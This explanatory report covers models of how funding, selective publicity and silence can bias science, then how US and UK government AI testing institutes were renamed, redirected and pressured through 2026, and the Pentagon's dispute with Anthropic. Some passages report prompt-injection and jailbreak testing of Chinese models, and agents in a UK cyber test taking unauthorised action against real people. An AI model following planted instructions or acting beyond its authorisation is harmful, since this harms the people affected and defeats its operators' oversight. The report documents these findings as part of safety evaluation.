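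In Holman and Bruner's own, more elaborate model, twenty researchers choose between two treatments, one of which succeeds 50 percent of the time and the other 45 percent. Each researcher measures success a little differently, so the worse treatment can look better to some of them. Each tests whichever treatment they currently think is better and learns from their own results and their colleagues'. In each round, there is a 2 percent chance that someone leaves. The newcomer who replaces them copies an existing researcher's method and is more likely to copy someone who runs more trials.

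In Holman and Bruner's model, a company that sells the worse treatment pays for extra trials by any researcher whose method favors that treatment enough. The extra results sway colleagues immediately, and the funded researchers' higher output attracts successors who use the same method. Even modest funding made the community much less likely to settle on the better treatment, and more funding lowered the odds further. The simulated researchers ignore who pays them, so neither bribery nor unconscious loyalty can explain the result.

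The effect depends on researchers starting with different methods, because the company has nothing to select if they all measure success in the same way. Newcomers must also tend to copy productive researchers, and the company must be able to tell which methods favour it.

In the simulations, adding an independent funder to counter the bias could make it worse. A public agency that funded the most productive researchers ended up giving more money to people whose output the company had already raised. The agency helped only when it ignored company-funded trials when judging productivity. Such a rule might be unpopular because reviewers would have to disregard good work.

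Shared test standards are another possible remedy. Beyermann argues in *Bending Pharmaceutical Science* that drug approval rules limit industry's influence on research by limiting the variety of methods. A common test for dangerous AI capabilities could do the same, but whoever chose the test would have a great deal of power. If the patron in the invented example could make test B compulsory, the pooled hazard rate would immediately drop to 20 percent. Governments are often better placed than companies to impose a standard.

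Full publication would not stop this kind of selection, because the laboratories in the example already publish everything. It would let readers who sorted the results by test see that A and B disagreed and ask why.

The evidence from real science is limited. The heart drugs are only one case, and heartbeat studies might have spread without company money because they were much cheaper and faster. The simulation shows that selective funding alone could have caused the bias, but not how much of the bias it did cause.

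A government could bias a field's conclusions without any researcher lying if it rewarded methods for the answers they tend to give. Choosing which subjects to study is a different kind of influence. Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, writes that national security and industrial competitiveness drive the priorities of the Genesis Mission, a US Department of Energy programme to put AI agents to work throughout scientific research. Those priorities affect what gets studied, but they aren't evidence either way about whether the programme favours particular findings.

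### Selective sharing

A patron can also leave research alone and choose which results to publicise. In 1954 American tobacco companies set up a research committee that sent a pamphlet to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers. The pamphlet emphasised studies that favoured the industry and questioned the evidence against smoking. In *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) built a model to test whether this strategy could work even on people who reasoned correctly from the evidence they received.

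In the model, researchers choose between two options. They all know that option A succeeds half the time. Option B succeeds slightly more often, say 55 percent of the time, but the researchers know only that its rate is either 55 or 45 percent. Each researcher starts with a random degree of belief that B is better. Those who think B is probably better try it several times, while the others stay with A and produce no new evidence about B.

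After each round, researchers revise their beliefs in light of their own results and those of the colleagues they are in touch with. They use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability. With these success rates it becomes:

new odds = old odds × (0.55 / 0.45)^(successes − failures)

The odds are the probability that B is better divided by the probability that it is worse. Six successes in ten trials multiply the odds by about 1.5, and four successes divide them by about 1.5.

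Policymakers update in the same way but run no trials, and they start out sceptical of B. Each listens to some of the researchers. They also hear from a propagandist, who wants them to prefer A and passes on every result that seems to favour it, but nothing else.

In a hypothetical round, 20 researchers each try B ten times. Fifteen get six successes and the other five get four. Chance would produce roughly this split, since about 26 percent of ten-trial studies will show fewer than five successes even when the true rate is 55 percent. A policymaker initially believes there is a 25 percent chance that B is better. If she reads all 20 results, her estimate rises to 95 percent. If she hears one favourable result from a researcher she follows and the five unfavourable ones from the propagandist, it falls to 6 percent, even though every result she heard is true and she calculated correctly.

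Over many simulated rounds, policymakers often became almost certain that A was better, while the researchers correctly agreed on B. Policymakers did better when they followed more researchers. In the invented round, a policymaker who followed 12 of the 20 researchers, including three with unfavourable results, would reach 33 percent, even though she would hear those three results twice.

Larger studies also protect policymakers because they mislead less often. If the true success rate is 55 percent, about 13 percent of 100-trial studies will show success in fewer than half their trials, compared with fewer than 0.1 percent of 1,000-trial studies. Having more researchers does not necessarily help, because if policymakers keep following the same number of people, a larger field may give the propagandist more misleading results to choose from. A long scientific debate can have the same effect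 by giving the propagandist more time.

Weatherall and colleagues also tested a propagandist who runs honest experiments but hides the unwelcome results. This propagandist does best with the smallest possible studies. With 1,000 trials of B, the propagandist could run each as a separate study and publish only the failures, on average about 450 of them, and none of the successes.

Publishing every result would defeat a propagandist who depends on hiding some of them. It does much less against one who selectively shares other people's work, because in that version of the model researchers already share all their results. Policymakers also need to see a fair sample. Journalists can unintentionally make this harder. In another simulation, a journalist who reported one result for each side in every round never improved policymakers' beliefs and often made policymakers much slower to learn the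 truth. Weatherall and colleagues suggest that funders pay for a few large studies rather than many small ones, or that scientists combine small studies before publishing them.

The policymakers in this model are more trusting than many real ones. They never question why the propagandist always shares unfavorable results about B, and they often count the same result twice. When Weatherall and colleagues removed the double counting, the propagandist had less influence, especially on policymakers who followed many researchers, but the overall pattern remained. The team did not test policymakers who discount a biased source. They would probably be harder to fool, although some apparently sensible rules for distrusting sources can leave a community permanently divided.

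Weatherall and colleagues rely on historians of the tobacco industry for evidence that this has happened. Company documents show that executives chose the strategy deliberately and that the companies' own research had already linked smoking to health risks. But smoking was popular, even among doctors and legislators, and the companies made large political donations, so governments might have acted slowly anyway. The researchers accept that modelling alone cannot prove that the strategy caused the delay.

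A government could mislead its own legislature by quoting only the reassuring evaluations of AI models, and a campaign group could do the same with the alarming ones. Either would be harder to catch than someone who faked results, because a fact-checker would find every quotation accurate.

### Silence and sudden reversal

Researchers may also reach a conclusion and keep it to themselves. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, explains how this can make a whole society misjudge its own opinions. His subject is revolution. He assumes that people choose a public position by weighing two things:

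value of a public position = reputation gained + integrity kept

Taking a public position helps a person's reputation more when more people openly hold it, and compromises their integrity more the further it is from what they privately believe. Kuran leaves out a person's influence on who governs, because one individual has hardly any. When few people openly oppose a government, even people who dislike it will support it in public, and each of them makes opposition look rarer to everyone else.

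The Iranian revolution of 1979 is his main example. In a September 1977 study, the CIA judged the Shah's position very secure. As late as the spring of 1978, Ayatollah Khomeini, who was leading the revolution from exile, privately told associates that the Shah would survive. The Shah fell in January 1979.

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) gives a simple way to calculate such shifts. A person's threshold is the number of other people who must act before that person will. If ten researchers all doubt an official claim about AI safety, their thresholds for saying so might be 0, 1, 2, and so on up to 9. The researcher with threshold 0 speaks first, which is enough for the one with threshold 1 to speak, then the one with threshold 2, until all ten have spoken.

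Without the researcher whose threshold is 0, nobody speaks. The other nine still doubt the claim, but each is waiting for someone else to speak first. A government that wanted silence would only have to dismiss or win over one person.

The silence can end just as abruptly. Suppose the most cautious of the nine, whose threshold is 9, gets a secure job and becomes willing to speak first. Once she does, the researcher with threshold 1 speaks too, then the one with threshold 2, and so on until all nine have spoken. To an outsider, it would look as if nine experts had suddenly changed their minds, though none had.

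Strictly speaking, preference falsification means stating a view one does not hold, which is hard to distinguish from lying. The ten researchers only keep quiet. Kuran's model assumes that everyone publicly takes one of two sides, so Granovetter's model is a better fit for a field where researchers stay silent.

The result depends heavily on how the thresholds are spaced. In Granovetter's example, 100 people with thresholds from 0 to 99 all join a riot. Changing one person's threshold from 1 to 2 leaves a single rioter. The two crowds are almost identical, so an observer can't infer what people want from what they do.

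The model also assumes that people know exactly how many others have acted and never deviate from their thresholds. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, relaxed the second assumption by giving everyone a small chance of acting too early or failing to act when expected. Most of the fragility disappeared, because someone occasionally acted early and others could then follow. Even some groups with too few instigators began to act. These effects were stronger in larger groups, so silencing a big field by removing one person is probably much harder than in the example of ten researchers.

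Independent funders could weaken this kind of silence by giving a few researchers less to lose, since others may speak up once one colleague has. An agreed test with compulsory publication would do more, because researchers would no longer decide whether to release an unwelcome result, though they could still keep quiet about what they thought it meant.

Macy and Evtushenko point out that Granovetter did not test his model on real groups, though later researchers have applied related ideas to cases such as the Monday demonstrations in Leipzig and defections from political parties. The model is hard to test on scientific fields because researchers' private opinions are hidden. For example, American economists used fewer flagged words in 2025, which is consistent with fear, but nobody asked them what they privately thought.

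The sudden return of sociology in China also fits the model only loosely. Fei Xiaotong had probably been hiding his views, but the party had just made sociology safer for everyone, so nobody had to wait for a colleague to speak first.

A dissenter who claims that colleagues secretly agree may be right, but the colleagues' silence does not support the claim, because people who accept the official view are silent too. Kuran defines a private preference as the choice a person would make in a secret ballot, and an anonymous survey of the field would come close to such a ballot.

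## What have the United States and Britain asked of their government AI safety institutes?

In November 2023 Britain and the United States announced the first government institutes for testing the safety of advanced AI. Both governments have since dropped "safety" from their institute's name and changed what it studies. American officials have also repeatedly changed who runs theirs and restricted what it publishes. No public evidence shows that either government altered a result.

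| Date | Step | What it touched |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Trump calls for AI free from "ideological bias" | Words |
| February 2025 | Vance plays down AI safety in Paris | Words |
| February 2025 | Britain replaces "safety" with "security" and drops work on bias | Words, topics |
| March 2025 | NIST revises its research agreement with outside partners | Words, topics |
| June 2025 | The US institute becomes CAISI | Words, topics |
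| July 2025 | The AI Action Plan orders cuts to the federal risk framework | Words, topics |
| September 2025 | CAISI tests DeepSeek's models for Chinese party narratives | Topics |
| April 2026 | The White House removes Collin Burns | People |
| May 2026 | NIST's consortium drops "safety"; a notice of testing agreements disappears | Words, publication |
| June 2026 | Officials ask CAISI to stop publishing model assessments | Publication |
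| July 2026 | Chris Fall resigns | People |
| September 2026 | Trump orders the switch to "super intelligence"; CAISI becomes CAISSI | Words |
| October–November 2026 | Reports say CAISSI officials will answer to the White House | People |

### New American priorities in 2025

President Trump repealed Joe Biden's order on AI within hours of taking office, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). Biden's order had required companies to share safety data on advanced systems with the government. Trump's own order of 23 January called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". It told officials to review what agencies had done under Biden's order but contained no direct instructions to researchers.

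On 11 February Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He argued that excessive regulation could kill the industry. He added that when a large company asks for safety rules, governments should consider whether the rules would mainly protect that company. The speech didn't change any scientist's duties, but staff at the US AI Safety Institute would almost certainly have understood that it had implications for their work.

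In March NIST sent a revised research agreement to members of the institute's consortium, a group of companies, universities and nonprofits that helped to develop tests and guidelines. Wired reported that NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members. In the old agreement, NIST had encouraged members to find and fix model behaviour that discriminated by gender, race, age or wealth. In the new one, it left this out and asked them to prioritise reducing "ideological bias".

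Some later accounts are unclear about who received these instructions. Capacity's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'* describes them as instructions to the institute's staff, including encouragement to test tools that would "expand America's global AI position". Wired's report was about the consortium's members, who worked for other organisations and could leave the consortium without losing their jobs. American law also bars agencies from paying their partners under agreements of this kind, so the members had less at stake than a scientist with a federal grant.

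The revised agreement still steered research. NIST had stopped asking teams to measure whether models treat women unfairly and started asking them to measure whether models treat conservatives unfairly, though a team can use much the same methods for both. Political slant in chatbots is reasonable to study, but a request to reduce it assumes that it exists, and a team that found none would have had an awkward result to report. Wired did not describe any rule against reporting such a result.

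The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and that these standards would no longer limit innovators. He told the centre to examine "demonstrable risks" and to defend American companies against burdensome foreign regulation.

Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, objects that CAISI was to be industry's main contact in government, whereas the institute had set out to work with academics and civil society. But she also describes how the institute's focus narrowed under Biden. At its first public workshop, in November 2023, NIST proposed a working group on society and technology. Oduro asked that every group address issues such as discrimination. NIST did not adopt her suggestion, and the society group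 became one on safety and security.

CAISI's duty to defend American technology abroad gives it a conflict of interest, because a poor result for an American model could strengthen the case for foreign regulation. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still included the duty in the centre's remit in November 2026, along with a goal of American "dominance" of international standards. The five focus areas that NIST (2026) presented for CAISI in March 2026 began with spreading AI through the American economy and did not mention safety.

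The work itself changed less than these lists suggest. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 analysis, reports that the centre had kept testing frontier models as it did under Biden. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, was still its head of AI safety. Transformer is sympathetic to such work, and its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also pays for AI safety research.

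In its AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that companies use to decide which dangers to look for. The administration said it wanted to protect free speech and have AI pursue objective truth. Companies could still test their chatbots for misinformation, but the guide would no longer mention it. The plan also called for research into how AI models work internally and how people can control them, both central questions in AI safety.

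### Testing Chinese models for party narratives

Under the Action Plan, CAISI also had to study whether Chinese models repeated the Communist Party's talking points. On 30 September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose cheap, capable systems had alarmed American officials that January.

Most of the evaluation was ordinary security testing. CAISI hid malicious instructions in AI agents' tasks, and agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow them than agents based on leading American models. When testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, that model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. CAISI also counted how often the models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives that it judged inaccurate or misleading, and found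 that DeepSeek's models did so four times as often as the American ones.

The finding about narratives is plausible, given China's rule on core socialist values, and an agency considering a Chinese model has good reason to want to know about it. But the test covered only one government's narratives. A model that repeated false claims popular in Washington would have passed, so the result can't show whether American models are politically neutral.

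Lutnick said the report showed that American AI "dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The centre's measurements supported only a narrower conclusion about a few models from one Chinese company. His statement did not change the centre's findings.

CAISI did not repeat the political test in every later report. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), on another Chinese model, measures general ability, hacking skill, resistance to hijacking and safeguards against misuse, but no section covers party narratives.

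### Two directors leave in 2026

In April 2026 the White House forced Collin Burns out four days after he became director. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times, reports that some officials linked his removal to the administration's feud with Anthropic, where he had worked. A government could reasonably worry that a director would favour his former employer, but officials knew where Burns had worked when they hired him, and four days gave them almost no chance to judge how he handled such conflicts.

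Chris Fall took over, and in May CAISI announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would give it access to their models for testing. The agreements built on older ones that the centre had renegotiated to fit Lutnick's directives, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The announcement soon disappeared from the centre's website. According to the Journal's sources, White House officials had asked CAISI to take it down while they finished an executive order on testing. The same month, CAISI's consortium dropped "safety" from its name. According to The National, NIST said that this change, too, would help carry out the Action Plan, and that the consortium would continue some of its earlier work.

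Fall resigned in July after three months. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* confirms his departure but gives no reason for it, so it is weak evidence of political pressure. The Commerce Department said at the time that it might name a permanent director within weeks. It had not done so by November, and the head of NIST was also acting as the centre's director.

### What the publication halt stopped

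Trump signed the testing order in June. The following week the Journal, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented the order. A White House spokeswoman did not confirm or deny the report. She said the whole administration was working closely together and that Cairncross was protecting the public while promoting innovation.

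Security is a reasonable argument for holding back some results, since a detailed assessment of a model's hacking ability could help an attacker choose a tool or find a gap in the model's safeguards. But some of the Journal's sources saw a contest for control. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted security officials to have more say in testing, while other officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

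CAISI continued to publish some of its work after the reported request, so the claim that it had stopped publishing its research, which the Associated Press repeated in November, is too broad. It released its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July, weeks after the request. Six days later it published a joint report with its British counterpart, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes guidance that CAISI issued in the autumn with two security agencies on what developers should do when AI agents get round their operators' controls. The guidance is voluntary, but it deals with one of the main concerns of AI safety research.

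Both July assessments were of Chinese models. A list of NIST's news from mid-November includes evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3, but no separate evaluation of an American model. The American and British institutes had published a joint evaluation of OpenAI's o1 in December 2024.

American models appear in the newer reports for comparison. The GLM-5.2 assessment shows that Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57.2 percent on a test of building software exploits, against 21.4 percent for the Chinese model, but it does not include CAISI's conclusions about the dangers of Mythos itself. The companies' own documents do not provide those conclusions either. Transformer notes that OpenAI and Anthropic credited UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities in their 2026 models and credited CAISI with none. CAISI may have found nothing, or it may have reported problems privately.

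Publishing mainly about Chinese models resembles selective sharing, because the public learns more about the weaknesses of foreign systems than of American ones. However, the centre's public reports already focused on Chinese models before June, so the halt alone cannot explain the pattern.

### "Super intelligence" and the White House

After Trump's "super intelligence" order of 29 September, CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. According to Mondaq's summary, *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"*, the order's rationale was that "artificial intelligence" suggests a technology that merely imitates or automates human intelligence. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented the change as the start of a new era.

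*What's In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, reports that the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old term where the order applies. The order sets no penalties, but on 8 October Trump posted that the White House considered anyone who kept saying "artificial intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY". The post might lead a university researcher to change a grant application even though the order gives no reason to, as some health researchers changed theirs after seeing their names on a list in 2003.

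The order also required the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to propose a legal definition of "super intelligence" by late November. Only Congress can put a new definition into law, and doing so could affect research, because the laws that authorise NIST's work on AI standards and federal AI research rely on the existing definition of AI. A narrower definition might exclude some systems from those programmes.

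Who supervises the centre could matter more than its name. On 12 October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. According to the same report, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier. If so, Cairncross was already helping to manage it when he reportedly told it to stop publishing.

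In November the Associated Press reported, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It cited two former government officials, who asked for anonymity to protect current staff. An informal arrangement is hard to check from outside, because a White House official might ask for a change to a draft without leaving a written instruction for Congress or a journalist to find.

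### Britain's change from safety to security

On 14 February 2025, three days after Vance's speech in Paris, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed his government's institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" but on the most serious risks, such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks. A new team would work with the Home Office on criminal uses of AI, including fraud and the production of child sexual abuse images.

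Kyle said the institute's work would not change. Most of it did not, but the institute had previously included bias among the social effects of AI that it might evaluate. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, criticised the government for explicitly dropping the subject. Britain's equality and data-protection regulators still had duties concerning discrimination, but they lacked the safety institute's early access to models.

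The timing makes it look as though ministers wanted to please Washington, because Britain had just joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris summit's declaration. But no public document shows that American officials asked for the new name, and the British government had its own reasons to emphasise crime and national security. The institute had also concentrated on catastrophic risks from the beginning, so the narrower remit may have confirmed what its staff were already doing.

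UK AISI's later work suggests that "security" has not displaced safety research. In March 2025 it set out its approach to technical solutions for misuse and for loss of control, the risk that people could not correct or stop an AI system. It announced 20 "systemic safety" grants in April and a research agenda in May. In July it launched the Alignment Project, an international fund of about £15 million for alignment research. A government that wanted to suppress concern about uncontrollable AI would be unlikely to fund this research.

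UK AISI has also continued to publish. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* was the first public analysis of two years of its test results, covering models the institute had examined since November 2023. In 2026 it disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained and unauthorised action against real people and organisations during one of its routine cyber tests. This disclosure is better evidence of independence than a report on someone else's failure, because it embarrassed the institute and gave critics a reason to question its competence.

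But the British institute's openness about loss of control doesn't show how it would treat an unwelcome result on bias. The government avoided that test when it removed bias from the institute's remit.

### Has either government altered a result?

None of the official documents or news reports described here shows that an official changed a measurement, rewrote a conclusion or ordered a scientist to reach a particular conclusion. The Associated Press reports that critics fear the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings under the new arrangement, but none of the critics it quotes claims to know of a case where this has happened.

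The GLM-5.2 assessment is somewhat reassuring about the summer of 2026, because its findings were more favorable than officials who wanted to discourage the use of Chinese AI would have liked. CAISI found that the model was probably the most capable open-weight system at its release, with overall ability similar to an OpenAI model from six months earlier. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks that CAISI tried on it succeeded. On one mathematics test it scored 97.8 percent, ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at 95.7 percent, though the gap was within the margin of error.

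CAISI also took care to test the model fairly. For the mathematics tests, it used a prompt from the model's developer. Scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it. CAISI also reproduced two of the developer's published results to check that it had set up the model correctly.

Some of the less favourable results are harder to check. Z.ai placed its model between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a test in which a model rewrites a program in another language. PortBench is CAISI's own test and is not public. This is good practice because developers can't train their models on the answers, but outsiders can't repeat the test either.

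The assessment of Kimi K3 has an additional safeguard because the British government also put its name to it. An American official who wanted to change the figures would have needed British scientists to agree. The two institutes found the model well behind the best American systems. In a simulated attack on a company's network, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. They also reported that it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

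All this evidence comes from reports that the centre was able to publish, so it cannot rule out that unpublished assessments were changed, or that one was withheld because of its conclusion. The documented damage so far is that Congress and outside researchers have lost access to some of the centre's work and therefore cannot check whether the rest is complete.

### The case for being close to the White House

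Some people argue that the centre's move towards the White House could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money, the Associated Press reports. The events of the previous summer support the point about prominence, since the centre's independence did not help it much if nobody with power read its findings. In June, Straight Arrow News reported, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop foreign users from reaching Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its most capable models. CAISI, which belongs to that department, appears to have tested one of the models days earlier. But Transformer reports that its evaluations had little influence on the decision, which emerged from a struggle among people with better access to the president.

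Kratsios also looks like a useful ally. In July he told a House committee that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The centre's regular budget of $10 million had not grown in three years. Transformer estimates that the centre has about $15 million for 2026, including half of a two-year government loan, and that UK AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff.

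UK AISI is also close to the government's leadership. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director came from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The institute has no regulatory powers, but its findings reach regulators and the National Cyber Security Centre. It has still kept publishing results, which suggests that a testing body can have influence in government and report its findings publicly.

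The American centre has so far gained little in return for this closeness. By November it had neither a larger regular budget nor a permanent director. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that called for secrecy, at the expense of privacy, consumer protection and civil rights. Because security agencies can keep more of their work secret than NIST usually does, the centre may gain influence over decisions that the public cannot evaluate.

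Congress could fund CAISI without making it depend on the White House's goodwill. In June the House science committee unanimously advanced a bill that would establish the centre in law and authorise $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need about $100 million. He withdrew an amendment for that amount because nobody yet knew exactly how much work the centre would have to do.

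## Does pressure on AI companies and nonprofits reach their research?

Since 2025 the US government has pressed AI companies hard over their products and contracts, but there is much less evidence that this has affected their research. Companies that sell AI models to the government also employ many of the people who study how to make those models safe. Officials can decide which models to buy, which suppliers to exclude and who may use a model, though they do not control what these researchers conclude. Under this pressure, a company might retrain a model, drop a research topic or discourage staff from publishing something that would annoy a large customer.

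### The "woke AI" order

President Trump's order of 23 July 2025 requires federal agencies to buy only large language models developed according to two principles. The first is "truth-seeking", meaning that a model answers factual questions truthfully and acknowledges uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second is "ideological neutrality", meaning that developers must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

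*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025) gives three examples of the problem. One model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's Founding Fathers in its pictures. Another refused to produce images celebrating white people's achievements but produced them for people of other races. A third told a user not to "misgender" anyone, even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The first example is a plain factual error, and an agency has good reason to avoid a model that makes it.

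The order is less clear about contested subjects. Its definition of "diversity, equity, and inclusion" covers distorting facts about race and sex, but also the "incorporation" of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, which social scientists study and debate. A model that accurately summarised research on unconscious bias would satisfy the first principle, but a supplier couldn't tell from the order whether the model would breach the second.

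In December the White House budget office told agencies how to apply the order. Under the Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), agencies must ask a supplier for:

- its policy on acceptable use
- a "card" summarising essential facts about the model, the system or the data, such as known risks and test scores
- guidance for users
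- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

An agency that wants more information can ask about training, content filters and the standing instructions a company gives its model. It can also ask how the company tested the model for bias, what the results were, and whether the company altered the model to satisfy a foreign government. The guidance sets no passing score, so each agency has to decide whether a model is neutral. If a supplier refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract and, under the order, charge the supplier for removing the model.

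Some critics think the policy is too weak, and others think it is too easy to abuse. Hickok (2026) objects that the guidance lets suppliers evaluate themselves and barely scrutinises existing contracts. The Brennan Center's *How Trump's AI Policy Could Compromise the Technology* (2025), published before the guidance, warns that the order is vague enough for officials to punish almost any answer they dislike. Companies might then block whole subjects or train their models to favour official views, and the public would get the altered answers too, because companies build their consumer products on the same models. The Brennan Center concedes that companies might only change how they describe their products. Both criticisms could be right, since a policy with weak routine checks can still give officials a pretext to punish a company when its chatbot embarrasses them.

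As written, the guidance is milder than the Brennan Center feared and mostly calls for documents. It excludes the test methods and standards that agencies develop for general use, so it does not govern how CAISI examines models. The Department of Energy (2026) addressed its instructions for carrying out the policy to contracting officers, who buy software, and not to scientists.

Pressure is most likely to affect research through the optional bias tests. A company chooses its own test and has a commercial reason to prefer one that its models pass, so lenient methods could spread without anyone faking a result. An agency might notice this if it asks for the method as well as the score.

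Trump went further than the order when he encouraged "all American companies" at the signing to reject "poisonous Marxism in our technology", as Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) reports. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, later accused Anthropic of building "woke AI". Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt, who study free speech, write that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly defended the company. They see this as a sign of official pressure on private speech, though their comparison of major economies ranked the United States as the most protective of speech in generative AI. Amodei's reply shows that Anthropic cared what the White House thought of it, but it is not evidence that the company changed a model or a study.

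### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms of use prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

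In a January 2026 memorandum, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon AI contract. The memorandum's section on "Responsible AI" was subtitled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that defence contractors could no longer do business with it. The formal designations followed in early March.

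Anthropic's argument about weapons was partly technical. It believed that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how much harm a mistake might do. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company's proposals came from its knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. The company also said that giving up the limits would contradict its values.

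The Pentagon held that a supplier should not be able to veto lawful military decisions. WFMD reports that its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted is illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. If so, Anthropic's limits would have restricted the military little at first. But the department might still not want to argue with a supplier during a war about what a contract means.

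In November 2026 Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told CNBC that Anthropic's terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management, so the Pentagon's contractors could not use Claude for the work it needed from them (Freedom Bunker, *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). His description of the restrictions is much broader than the California court's account, which mentions only the limits on surveillance and autonomous warfare as still in dispute when the talks failed.

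The dispute was closely related to research because one of the limits depended on a judgement about what the model could safely do. But Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" when he met its representatives. In the court's account of the talks, the Pentagon wanted a different contract and did not ask Anthropic to retract a finding or stop a study.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the two designations separately because they rested on different laws.

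| | California district court, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit appeals court, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct can create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Good-faith restrictions on use | Not a supply chain risk | Can be a supply chain risk |
| Free-speech claim | Upheld | Rejected |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation stands |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum. Officials had first argued that Anthropic could access Claude after delivery, then backed away from that claim. They also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Their remaining reason was distrust of Anthropic, based partly on its "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

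Lin thought the government had not behaved as if it really feared sabotage. Hegseth had just threatened to declare Claude essential to national security, and after the ban his department kept negotiating, saying "we are very close here". She ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism, though she accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

The appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon. The second law covers the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product's design or operation. The majority held that Anthropic had done this by training Claude not to perform certain tasks, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The judges had "no reason to doubt" the company's good intentions but said the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's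 *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a supplier that openly and honestly enforces limits on its product is not the kind of risk the law covers, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

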